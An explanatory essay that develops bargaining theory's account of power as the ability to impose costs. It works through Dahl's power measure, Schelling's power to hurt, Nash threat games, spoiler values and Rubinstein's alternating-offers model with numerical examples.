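# Power as the Ability to Impose Costs: What Bargaining Theory Explains About Coercion and Authority

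## What does it mean to say that power is the ability to impose costs?

Power over other people is the ability to get them to do what one wants when they would otherwise act differently. Police officers have it over drivers, and employers have it over staff. Scholars have long disagreed about what it rests on. One answer comes from bargaining theory, which studies how two parties split a gain they can have only if they agree. It is part of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. According to bargaining theory, power is fundamentally the ability to impose costs. Someone who can make disagreement costly for another person will tend to get a better agreement, often without stating a threat.

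Power as the ability to impose costs is a broader idea than coercion in the ordinary sense, which means getting someone to comply by threatening harm they can avoid by complying. It is also more exact, because bargaining theory quantifies how much better an agreement the party with this ability will get.

### What Dahl's definition leaves out

Most modern discussions of power start from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". The word "otherwise" matters because it requires A to change what B does. If a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, their compliance doesn't show that he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same drivers from their usual route does have some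 power over them.

Dahl made this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain act if A makes a certain move, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not make the move. The amount of A's power, for that move and that act, is

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail Jones for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, remarked that negative power is still usable influence, because someone who expects a spiteful response can order the opposite of what he wants.

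M does not include B's reason for acting. Dahl scored a president's television appeal for higher taxes the same way as the threat to Jones. If the Senate passes the increase with probability 0.4 after an appeal and 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. Jones reads because failing the course would hurt, while the senators may have found the speech convincing or may fear their voters. Dahl recognized this difference and asked researchers to record the base of a person's power (here the right to fail a student), the means of using it (the threat), and the range of acts it affects. But he held that bases and means help in comparing two people's power only if they help researchers infer how others will respond, and neither enters the formula.

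A measure of power can credit people with influence they don't have. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of who had worked for which bill, so they used each senator's own vote as a sign of what he had worked for beforehand. By this measure, a senator who merely guesses which side will win and votes with it looks powerful. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

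*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz 1963) illustrates the missing reason more clearly with a thought experiment in which an armed sentry levels his gun at an approaching man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts, perhaps because he is afraid of the gun. Or perhaps he is a trained soldier who thinks people should obey sentries, in which case he would have halted for an unarmed one too. An observer who saw only the order and the halt would give the sentry the same M in both cases.

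Bachrach and Baratz defined power narrowly. A has power over B only if the two want different things, B gives way, and B does so for fear of losing something he values more than what he gives up. A soldier who obeys without this fear is responding to authority, which they regarded as the opposite of power. Their definition is inconvenient for asking what power rests on, because if only fearful compliance counts, then all power comes from the ability to inflict losses by definition. Dahl's wider definition leaves the question open. The economist John Harsanyi kept the wider definition but argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962) that a measure of power must include what refusal would cost B and what exerting the power costs A.

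### Taking and hurting

Only some uses of force give B a reason to comply. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) distinguished brute force, which takes or holds a thing regardless of what the other side wants, from the power to hurt, which gets the other side to hand it over. In his example from unarmed combat, a man can disable another with a blow, but to make him walk to jail he needs a painful hold that eases as long as the prisoner walks.

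Armies can cancel out each other's brute force, but the pain one side suffers does little to reduce the other's, so both sides may be able to hurt each other even if neither can win. Brute force succeeds when it is used, whereas the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because a threat that A has to carry out has already failed to get compliance.

For the power to hurt to work, Schelling argued, the victim must anticipate the harm and must be able to avoid it by accommodation. A little algebra makes both conditions visible. Let h be how bad the harm would be for B, and c what compliance would cost B. Let p be the probability of harm that B expects after refusing, and q the probability B expects after complying. Then B does better to comply when

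(p − q) × h > c

If B does not see the harm coming, p is close to zero and so is the left side. If the harm will come whether or not B complies, p and q are equal and the left side is zero, however large h is. Schelling writes that the prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice". With a harm of 50, a compliance cost of 10, p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the left side is 20 and B should give in. If q is 0.4 instead, compliance reduces the risk only slightly, the left side falls to 5, and B should refuse. A coercer therefore needs B to believe both the threat and the assurance that complying will avert the harm.

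All four quantities are as B sees them, and coercers tend to misjudge B's view. Bachrach and Baratz collected examples of how B's view matters. A sentry who shouts at a man who doesn't understand English has, for the moment, no power over him. A congressman may welcome a president's attempt to drive him out of office if he thinks the attack will win him votes. Black protesters who sat in at segregated premises in the American South knew that they risked injury but cared more about their cause. Indians who sat down on railway tracks in defiance of the British counted on the British being unwilling to kill them, so p was low although h was enormous.

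A's preferences matter too. If A valued B's suffering above all else, A would hurt B and there would be nothing to negotiate. Coercion can work when A prefers B's compliance to B's pain, and B would rather comply than suffer. Both sides then prefer some settlement to violence, which gives coercion the structure of a bargain.

A threat does not have to be spoken. Schelling observed that when American troops reached Mexico City in 1847, they did not have to describe what they could do to it, because the Mexican government had seen them shell Vera Cruz earlier that year. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged by European standards, but Schelling thought violence still made the Danes submit. Peace and politeness are therefore poor evidence that coercion is absent. They are not evidence of a hidden threat either, so an analyst who infers one has to show what the harm would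 have been and why the victim expected it.

### Dividing 100

Schelling called the power to hurt "bargaining power" but gave no rule for how much a party can gain from it. The mathematician John Nash had supplied one sixteen years earlier in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way and have to agree on one.

Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it. If they do not agree, each gets some other amount, and this pair of amounts is the disagreement point. Write d_A and d_B for the two disagreement payoffs, and x and y for the shares under an agreement. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement:

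(x − d_A) × (y − d_B)

If both get nothing when talks fail, the product is x times y. A split of 60 and 40 gives 2,400, while 50 and 50 gives 2,500, the maximum. Now suppose that A will get 20 if talks fail and B will still get nothing. An even split gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 50, for a product of 1,500. At 60 and 40, each gains 40 and the product is 1,600, the new maximum. A's share has risen from 50 to 60, although the total to be divided is the same and A has not become a better negotiator. The result is the same as giving each side its disagreement payoff and then splitting the remaining 80 equally.

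Nash derived the rule of maximising a product, which looks arbitrary, from conditions that a reasonable solution ought to meet. The economist Osborne (2018) lists these in their now standard form as four axioms. The parties must not settle on one agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they must do equally well. The units used to measure each person's satisfaction must not affect which agreement they reach. Finally, if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they must still choose it when other options are removed.

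The proof starts by rescaling each person's satisfaction so that the agreement with the largest product of satisfactions sits at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have satisfactions that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a larger product. All the possible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the two satisfactions sum to 2. In that larger set, the two people are in identical positions, so they must be equally satisfied, and the only such agreement that wastes nothing is (1, 1). Removing the extra options doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the choice from the original set.

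The gains in the example are equal only because the two sides are bargaining over money, which they value in the same way. Nash also worked out a barter case in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. If they don't agree, each keeps his own things. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but the scales are arbitrary, so we can't conclude from them that Bill got the better deal.

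Nash's 1950 model assumes that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. More importantly here, it assumes that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A can walk away, but A cannot burn down B's house, so the model excludes the power to hurt. It takes the disagreement payoffs as given, as Rausser and Swinnen note, and Nash and Harsanyi only later let the parties choose threats that would change them.

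However, the calculation is the same whatever determines the disagreement point. If A gets nothing and B loses 20 when talks fail, the product becomes x times (y + 20), and the best split is again 60 for A and 40 for B. A gains as much when failure would leave B 20 worse off as when it would leave A 20 better off.

### The thesis, and the priest

More generally, power is the capacity to make disagreement costly, and an explicit threat is one case of it. The terms depend on the loss B expects if there is no agreement, and A's words matter only so far as they change that expectation. In *Non coercive power* (2008), storekeepers pay protection money after a few mysterious fires, and the people collecting it don't need to make an explicit threat. *Three views on economic power* (Chirat and Lojkine, 2024) gives a case with no wrongdoer, in which a government shapes its policies to please the investors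 who buy its bonds, although no investor has told it to.

A formal definition by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, which Riker summarises, comes close to equating power with the ability to impose costs. It defines A's power over B as the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that A can bring about for B. Dahl measured power by compliance and left out the stakes. Karlsson did nearly the reverse, so on his definition A may have great power over a B who never obeys. Riker saw a further difficulty when more than two people are involved. Someone with a great capacity to punish may frighten the others into combining against him, and he then has less control over events even though he has more control over their payoffs.

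The emperor Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424, seems to be a different kind of counterexample. In *Three Notions of "Power"*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Wentworth recalls that foreign envoys made a show of submission to the emperor and often went home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Wentworth concludes that dominance is different from bargaining power. But comparing the gifts leaves out the value of the show of submission to the emperor, which weakens the case. A commenter on the essay preferred to define dominance as a credible ability and willingness to impose costs on particular agents, which would make the emperor's dominance consistent with the thesis.

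A priest's power is harder to explain as the ability to impose costs. Suppose a parishioner steals money without anyone noticing, then confesses to a priest, who tells him to return it, and he does. Left alone, he would almost certainly have kept it, so by Dahl's measure the priest has a great deal of power over him. Yet the priest has no soldiers or court, and in this case makes no threat. If the thesis is right, the parishioner must expect to bear some cost for refusing.

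A parishioner might obey a priest to avoid several kinds of cost. Sermons on hell warn the congregation of what *Mechanisms of Social Control* calls God's coercive power, but a believer expects that punishment from God and not from the priest. The parishioner might also dread his own guilt. If any unpleasant consequence of disobedience counts, however, nobody could ever obey for another reason, and the thesis becomes an empty definition. For the thesis to have content, a cost has to be a loss that the priest's own action would cause, measured from a stated baseline. Either priests impose such costs, less visibly than a sentry does, or the thesis is incomplete and some power rests on something else, such as a belief that the priest has the right to command. The soldier who would have halted for an unarmed sentry suggests a test, which is whether the parishioner would still return the money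 if the priest could do nothing to him.

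## How does the ability to hurt someone improve a bargain?

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the bargainers choose the disagreement payoffs, which his 1950 model had taken as given. Each side first declares a threat, the action it will take if talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement payoffs. The two sides then negotiate and divide the gains over those payoffs by the 1950 rule. Both can foresee the division, so each declares the threat that will get it the best terms. If they agree, neither carries out its threat.

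Nash's first paper called *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), written for the research institute RAND, offered two ways to derive a solution. One starts from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The other models the negotiation as a game in which each side acts only for its own benefit. The second matters more for a theory of power, since a strong party may not care what an impartial judge would find reasonable.

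### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Suppose again that A and B can share 100 if they agree. If both get nothing without an agreement, they split the 100 evenly. But suppose A could respond to a failure to agree by damaging B's property, at some expense to itself, which would leave A with −10 and B with −40. Together they would have −50, so an agreement worth 100 is an improvement of 150. Each gets half of that improvement, 75, on top of the disagreement payoff, which gives A 65 and B 35. A gets 15 more than under the even split without damaging B's property.

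Greater harm does not always make a better threat. Suppose A has four options for what to do if the talks fail.

| A's plan if talks fail | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's lead over B | Agreed split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50, 50 |
| Moderate damage | −10 | −40 | 30 | 65, 35 |
| Severe damage | −60 | −80 | 20 | 60, 40 |
| Damage that hurts A more than B | −50 | −40 | −10 | 45, 55 |

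Severe damage would hurt B twice as much as moderate damage, but threatening it gets A a worse deal because A would also lose 60. The last option is worse for A than having no threat, so A would not declare it.

B also chooses a threat. Suppose that, whatever A does, B can strike back in a way that lowers A's payoff by 20 and B's by 5. If A does moderate damage and B strikes back, A ends with −30 and B with −45. Preparing this threat raises B's share of the agreement from 35 to 42.5, even though carrying it out would hurt B, because it would hurt A more.

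### Half the total, plus or minus half the lead

The pattern in these numbers follows from a short derivation. Let s be the total that A and B can share, and let d_A and d_B be their disagreement payoffs, as before. The gain from agreeing is s − d_A − d_B. A gets half of it on top of d_A:

A's share = d_A + ½(s − d_A − d_B) = ½s + ½(d_A − d_B)

B's share = ½s − ½(d_A − d_B)

The split depends only on the difference between the two sides' disagreement payoffs. A breakdown that leaves A at −10 and B at −40 gives the same split as one that leaves them at −1,010 and −1,040.

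A therefore wants to make the difference as large as possible, and B wants to make it as small as possible. This turns the choice of threats into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The mathematician John von Neumann had proved that every such game with a limited number of options has a value, v. Here this means that A can guarantee an average lead of at least v, and B can keep A's average lead down to v, if both may choose at random among their options. So the final shares are

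A: ½s + ½v, and B: ½s − ½v

In the example with retaliation, A's best threat is moderate damage and B's is to strike back. These threats make v 15, so A gets 50 plus half of 15, or 57.5.

The formula requires transferable payoffs, which means the players measure what they get in something like money and can give it to each other without loss. They must also be able to make binding agreements.

In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) constructed a game in which a difference in threat power is easy to overlook. A chooses a row and B chooses a column.

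| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses top | A 2, B 1 | A −1, B −2 |
| A chooses bottom | A −2, B −1 | A 1, B 2 |

The game looks symmetrical because every outcome has a counterpart with the two players' payoffs swapped. Each player can guarantee an average payoff of 0, and no more, by choosing at random in the right proportions. The highest combined payoff is 3, so an even split would give each player 1.5.

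However, if we subtract B's payoff from A's in each cell, both cells in the top row are 1 and both cells in the bottom row are −1. A can guarantee a payoff 1 higher than B's by choosing the top row. So v is 1, and the solution gives A 2 and B 1. If A has chosen top, B can reduce A's payoff by 3 by choosing right instead of left. But this also reduces B's payoff by 3, so B gains no bargaining advantage from it.

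### Competition as a threat

A threat in Nash's sense can be ordinary competition. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day the beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80, and if both vendors go to the same place, they split its customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1.

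Without an agreement, two vendors both work at the beach, where the first makes $300 and the second makes $100. If the second moved to the airport, he would make $80 and the first would make $600, raising their total from $400 to $680. But the second would lose $20 by moving, so the first has to pay him to go.

The payment calculation starts from an even split of the total, $340 each. In the zero-sum game of differences, each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, which puts the first vendor $200 ahead. Half of that lead, $100, moves from the second vendor's share to the first's, so the first should end with $440 and the second with $240. The first therefore pays the second $160 a day to stay at the airport. The second vendor has power because he could cost his rival $300 a day by going to the beach, even if he has no wish to harm anyone and has never mentioned going there.

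Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this solution the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". They split any two-person game into a cooperative game, where both players receive half the sum of the original payoffs, and a competitive game, where each receives half the difference between their own original payoff and the other's. A player's coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative game plus that player's value in the competitive game. They found that all the major solutions for bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give this answer when payoffs are transferable.

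The rules can give different answers if the vendors can't pay each other. Under Nash's rule, they would then toss a coin each day for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. The coco value also assumes that people care only about how much money they receive on average, so it leaves out the fear of a large loss. A poor man may give way to a rich one because he can't survive a bad outcome, and the formula would not include that weakness.

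### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

In Nash's theory, a threat can improve A's terms even if A would lose by carrying it out. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) includes a game in which A gets 1 and B gets 5 if each does what is best for himself. A can also reduce both of them to 0. An ordinary analysis ignores this option because A would lose 1 by using it. But the total available is 6 and the threat would leave both with 0, so Nash's solution gives each of them 3, and B pays A 2.

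If carrying out the threat hurts A more, leaving A with −1 and B with 0, A's share falls from 3 to 2.5. An older measure by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gives A 3.5 in both cases, because it compares the payoffs that each player can guarantee for themselves, which in this game are 1 for A and 0 for B. Shapley saw a problem with his method, which treats a threat that harms only the victim like one that harms both sides. Harsanyi corrected this in 1963 by following Nash and using the difference in payoffs.

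Such a bargain can leave someone worse off than no bargain. B ends with 3, but would have had 5 if A had been unable to threaten. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of bargaining between agents who cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) shows that bargaining from Nash's threats can give worse results than a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best he can given what the others do. The agreement makes both sides better off only compared with the breakdown they threatened each other with.

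Nash's two-stage game needs a way to hold the players to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015) reduced this problem in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* by studying people who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

### One spoiler and many victims

Power often involves one person facing many. Kohlberg and Neyman call people "spoilers" if their position is valuable because they can obstruct others. Their examples include a small lender who holds up a debt restructuring and a municipal employee who imposes excessive costs on builders seeking permits.

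They extended the two-person formula to assign a value to such a position. For every group that includes A, from A alone to everybody, the formula uses the largest lead in total payoff that the group can guarantee over the people outside it, with each side acting as a single player. A's value is the average of these leads, first over groups of the same size and then over the different sizes.

Suppose four people each get 1 if A allows production and 0 if he stops it. Alone, A would trail the other three by 1 to 3 if he allowed production, so he stops it and his lead over them is 0. With one ally, the two sides get equal amounts whether or not he stops it, so the lead is again 0. With two allies, A's side gets 3 and the other person gets 1, so the lead is 2. When all four are on the same side, they have the whole output of 4. A's position is worth the average of 0, 0, 2 and 4, which is 1.5,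 while each of the others gets five-sixths.

The same ability gains A nothing when there is only one other person. If A stopped production, each would lose 1, so the lead is 0 and they split the output of 2 evenly. As the number of people grows, however, A's value approaches a quarter of everything they produce, and each of the others gives up a quarter of an equal share.

The quarter comes from averaging over alliances of different sizes. Let x be the fraction of the population on A's side, including A. If x is above one-half, A's side does best by allowing production, and it leads by 2x − 1 of total output. If x is below one-half, A's side would trail, so it stops production, making the lead 0. The average over all values of x from 0 to 1 is one-quarter. Kohlberg and Neyman attribute the difference from the two-person case to A's ability to play some of the others off against each other,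 which doesn't require any of them to be weaker than A's single partner was.

The result changes if stopping production costs A something extra. In the group of four, each unit of extra cost reduces A's value by a quarter of a unit, until the cost reaches 2 and the advantage is gone. In a large population, suppose that the extra cost is a fraction c of the output A destroys. A's value is then

(1 − c)² × ¼ of total output

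A's share falls from 25% to 16% when c is 0.2, and to about 6% when c is 0.5. Without the cost, stopping production is worthwhile in half of the possible alliances, where it improves the lead by one-half on average. The cost reduces both of these halves to (1 − c)/2, so A's share, which is their product, becomes (1 − c)²/4. A penalty that seems small next to the harm can therefore remove a good part of the spoiler's advantage. The cost could be an expected fine or prison term, so Kohlberg and Neyman suggest using the model to compare ways of deterring corruption.

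### What a permit is worth to the person who grants it

The theory can also be applied to officials who could demand bribes. Suppose a regulator can either approve all of a large number of equally valuable projects or prohibit all of them, and personally gets nothing in either case. Under the theory, the regulator's position is worth 25% of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42% combined, and if three must approve, 53%. As the number of necessary approvals rises, the regulators' combined share approaches the whole output.

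If there are two regulators and the approval of either is enough, their combined share is only one-twelfth. Kohlberg and Neyman give this as about 8.5%, though it is closer to 8.3%. Adding a second regulator therefore raises the total that officials can extract if applicants need both approvals, but lowers it a great deal if applicants can turn to the other when one refuses, even when both officials are equally greedy.

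The power to refuse people one at a time is worth more than the power to refuse them all together. If an official decides on each project separately and can approve as many as he likes, his position is worth half of the total instead of a quarter. With separate permits, he can approve his allies' projects while refusing everyone else's, whereas a blanket prohibition would hurt his allies too.

An official who can issue only one licence is in an even stronger position, relative to what he has to give out. If n people want the licence and each has a project worth 100, the official's position is worth 100 × n/(n + 1). That is 50 with one applicant, about 67 with two, and close to 100 with many. The applicants are interchangeable, so he can refuse any one of them at almost no loss. If there are two applicants whose projects are worth 100 and 60, his position is worth 60. He can still threaten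 to refuse the better project, but licensing the other one would leave less for everyone to share.

These figures are calculations of how much an official could gain, not estimates of bribes anyone has paid. Kohlberg and Neyman present them as an indication of how strong the temptation is. The calculations also assume that every group can act together, although a crowd of strangers might find this much harder than the official does.

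The theory rests on five conditions, which together allow only one solution. First, the players reach the largest available total. Second, players in identical positions get the same amount. Third, a player whose actions affect nobody, and who never receives anything, gets nothing. Fourth, if the players play two unrelated games at once, each gets the sum of what he would get from the two games separately. Fifth, if no group can guarantee a lead over the rest, everyone gets the same amount. This last condition, which the 2021 paper applies only when the best available total is zero, brings threats into the solution. Because the theory assumes this condition, the mathematics isn't evidence that threats determine shares in real life. Such evidence has to come from observing people who can hurt each other, for example in laboratory experiments.

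In Kohlberg and Neyman's theory, gaining another option never reduces a player's value, so the theory doesn't account for Riker's warning that a person with a great capacity to punish may drive others to combine against him. The calculation includes the possibility that all the others will unite against A, but it gives that group the same weight whether or not A has frightened them. If frightening people makes them more likely to unite, the theory overstates what a feared person can get.

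### What Harsanyi added to Dahl's measure

Harsanyi proposed adding two costs to Dahl's measure of power, M. He called what it would cost B to refuse A the "strength" of A's power over B, and what A has to give up to acquire or use that power its "costs".

Dahl's example of the professor who threatens to fail Jones shows what a stronger threat adds. Suppose reading the book would be a loss of 5 to Jones and failing would be a loss of 50. Another professor might get the same M by threatening a loss of only 8. Both professors get the book read, but only the first could also have made Jones write an essay that he counted as a loss of 30. In the notation used earlier for Schelling's conditions, the strength of a professor's power corresponds to (p − q) × h, the harm weighted by how much compliance reduces its probability. M shows only whether that strength was enough for the demand the professor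 actually made.

People who rank equally on both M and strength can still differ in the costs of their power. A professor who would have to defend a failing grade before an appeals board can do as much to Jones as one whose colleagues never question him. But his costs are higher, so he has reason to threaten a failing grade less often and for more important things. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* lists strength and costs, along with Dahl's bases and means, among the things an adequate description of a power relation will typically cover.

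Harsanyi used a different measure, taken from game theory, for cases where each party can pressure the other. The example of dividing 100 shows why the loss from refusal is not enough to measure power. When A can bring about a disagreement that leaves A with −10 and B with −40, the two agree to split the 100 into 65 for A and 35 for B. If B rejected this split, B would fall from 35 to −40 and A from 65 to −10, so each would lose 75. The losses are equal because Nash's rule gives both sides equal gains over disagreement whenever payoffs are transferable. Under that rule, both sides always lose the same amount by abandoning the agreement, however unequal their power is. To see who is stronger, we have to compare what each could do to the other from a starting point that does not already depend on their power.

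Bargaining theory also changes what researchers can measure. In the vendors' example, the second vendor stays at the airport whether he receives $160 or $60 a day, since either is better than going to the beach. The first vendor's M is therefore the same in both cases. Nash's theory predicts the price of compliance, which M leaves out, and also accounts for the second vendor's power over the first. Kohlberg and Neyman's extension takes into account the number of people involved. A researcher who examined the spoiler's relation to each of the others separately, as Dahl's definition suggests, would find that the spoiler gained nothing from any of them alone.

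A companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (Harsanyi, 1962), covers groups in which everyone has some power over everyone else. It defines the amount of a person's power as roughly the probability that he can get the group to adopt a policy he prefers, and the strength of his power as how much incentive he can give the others to agree to his proposals. A committee member might often be on the winning side, and so have a large amount of power, even if he can offer or take away little. Harsanyi's measure generalises an earlier one by Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, which scores a committee member by how often his vote would turn a losing side into a winning one.

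### Threatening to cut off trade

Recent work on trade uses the same arithmetic. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models a country that threatens its rival with a trade crisis in order to extract a concession. Each government's loss in the crisis is the political pressure it would face at home, from shortages and from firms and workers who can no longer export. Write L_D for the defender's loss and L_C for the coercer's. If the defender makes a concession worth x, the crisis ends and so does the pressure on both governments. The defender has then gained L_D − x compared with the crisis, and the coercer has gained L_C + x. Nash's rule makes the two gains equal, so

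x = ½(L_D − L_C)

If the defender would lose 40 and the coercer 10, the defender concedes 15. A gained the same amount over an even split in the earlier example, where the losses were also 10 and 40. If the coercer would lose as much as the defender, the defender concedes nothing and the coercer has no reason to start. A large country that can ruin a small one's economy could therefore still have nothing to gain from threatening it, if the crisis would do the large country as much political harm at home.

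Kranz also includes a social norm against giving in to coercion. Under this norm, the defender's supplies can fall by a fraction α before the shortage puts any pressure on the government. Suppose the country normally uses 100 units of imported and domestic goods and would have 60 in a crisis, ignoring lost exports. Without the norm, its loss is 40. If α is 0.1, pressure begins only when supplies fall below 90, so the loss is 30 and the concession drops from 15 to 10. If α is 0.3, the loss is 10, equal to the coercer's, and the coercer gets no concession.

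The goods are just as scarce with the norm as without it, but the government is under less pressure to end the shortage. Bachrach and Baratz's protesters were similarly hard to coerce because they expected to be hurt and cared more about their cause than about the harm. Kranz assumes the strength of the norm rather than estimating it from past disputes, so the model shows what such a norm would do if a country had one. The losses are also all the defender's own estimates. A government that underestimates how much the coercer depends on its market will expect to concede more than it needs to, and may spend heavily on protection against a threat that the coercer would not have found worth making.

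A country can defend itself by reducing its own loss or by increasing the coercer's. It can produce more at home or buy from third countries that would keep supplying it in a crisis. It can also sell the coercer goods that are hard to replace. Even buying from the coercer can help if the coercer's exporters would suffer badly from losing the sales. Kranz calculates the minimum supply that would make a threat unprofitable and finds that a stronger norm against yielding lowers this minimum. A government whose population is willing to put up with shortages can therefore support fewer factories.

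## When does a capacity to hurt count, if using it is costly?

Nash's theory of threats assumes that a party will carry out a declared threat if the talks fail, even at a loss. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, B pays A 2 because A could give up his own 1 to wipe out B's 5. But if A cares only about his own payoff, he will keep the 1 even if B refuses to pay. B can foresee this, so B should refuse, and A's ability to destroy gains him nothing.

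The same objection applies to any threat that would hurt the person carrying it out, including most threats of strikes, boycotts and war. Many game theorists account for it by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best one for that side at every point the game could reach, even points it never does reach. A's plan to destroy everything after a refusal fails this test, because A would not want to follow it once refused.

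### Giving up the choice

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, accepted that someone who makes a threat of mutual harm may have "no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after". He argued that A can arrange in advance either to want to carry out the threat when the time comes or to be unable to stop it. B then makes the last decision, knowing that the threat will be carried out if B refuses.

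Schelling illustrated the tactic with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit doesn't help, since the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets his price because he has made paying more a worse option for himself than walking away.

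Schelling pointed out that the seller can undermine the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. A commitment therefore holds better if the people who could release A from it are hard to reach or have their own reasons to refuse.

Delegation is another way to make a threat credible. A driver who has been in an accident may not want the trouble of a lawsuit, but his insurance company has later settlements to consider, so its threat to sue is more convincing. Union officials can get a similar effect by stirring up their members. If management hopes to pay $1.60 an hour and the members have come to expect $2, officials who accept less may lose their positions.

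Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, added that officials' promises to their supporters strengthen their bargaining position only if the officials would lose enough by backing down. When both sides have made incompatible promises, the side that would lose less by backing down is more likely to give way. A weak elected government may therefore get more of a disputed territory than a dictator who can ignore public opinion. If both governments would lose a great deal by backing down, they may reach no agreement.

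A reputation can also give A a reason to carry out a threat at a loss. In the example above, A loses 1 by destroying everything. If he expects to meet ten more people in B's position, and each will give him 2 if they believe his threat, he gives up 1 to protect 20. This works only if the later opponents hear that he carried out the threat and he has enough bargains ahead of him. A union that negotiates with many employers can point to what it would lose elsewhere by conceding, while an employer with one plant and one union can't.

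The potential victim can use these tactics too. If B has already committed himself to refusing, A can only make sure that both of them suffer. B can also make himself impossible to reach. Schelling suggested that the law could confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom, though he admitted this might be impractical. Many universities don't let instructors change a recorded grade, so a student gains nothing by threatening them. These defences have to be in place before A commits himself. Being out of town when the message arrives doesn't help B if A can no longer withdraw the threat.

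### Risking a disaster

Some harms are so bad for both sides that hardly anyone would believe a threat to inflict them deliberately. Schelling's main example was nuclear war. The United States would not choose all-out war in response to a minor Soviet advance, and the Soviet government knew it. But a crisis puts both sides' forces on alert, which makes war through panic or a false alarm more likely. Schelling called a threat to create this kind of risk one that "leaves something to chance", because the side making it does not fully control whether disaster follows.

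The condition for compliance given earlier, (p − q) × h > c, shows why a small risk can be enough. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war and B would lose 30 by giving way. If B's refusal raises the probability of war by 5 percentage points, B's expected loss from refusing is 50, so B should give way. A would lose 1,000 by carrying out a threat of certain war, but only 50 on average by raising the risk by 5 points. If B misjudges the situation and refuses, there is still a 95% chance that both sides avoid war.

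However, 50 is still a cost. If the issue is worth only 10 to A, and B has already refused, A does better to calm things down than to keep running the risk. Leaving something to chance therefore reduces the credibility problem but doesn't remove it. Schelling replied that the risk often arises whether or not anyone wants it, because each side takes precautions for its own safety in a crisis. He also advised creating the risk by a step that A can't reverse, so that only B's withdrawal can end it. Otherwise the two sides may enter a contest of nerves.

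### The cost of waiting

A doesn't have to carry out any threat if delaying agreement hurts B. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts the offer, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the next round. The number of rounds has no limit, but each round of delay hurts both players.

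Suppose the pie is worth 100, and each round of delay costs A 2 and B 3. Let x be the amount A gets when it is A's turn to propose. We can work backwards from such a turn:

1. In the round before, B proposes. A could wait one round for x and lose 2, so B has to offer A x − 2. B keeps 102 − x.
2. In the round before that, A proposes. B could wait one round for 102 − x and lose 3, so A has to offer B only 99 − x. A keeps x + 1.

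Going back two rounds has raised A's share by 1. But A is in the same position every time he proposes, since the game never gets closer to an end, so his share should be the same too. His share can stay the same only if he already has everything and can't get more. A therefore takes all 100 when he proposes first. When B proposes first, B offers A 98 and keeps 2, the amount A saves by not waiting another round.

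B loses almost the whole pie because his cost is slightly higher than A's. The result would be the same if the costs were 2 and 2.01. If they were equal, the model would not give a single answer. It's hard to believe that real bargains are so sensitive. The extreme result depends on each player losing a fixed amount per round, regardless of the size of his eventual share.

Rubinstein also analysed delays that reduce the value of each player's share by a percentage. Let δ_A and δ_B be the fractions of value that remain after one round of waiting. If A proposes first, his share is

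100 × (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B)

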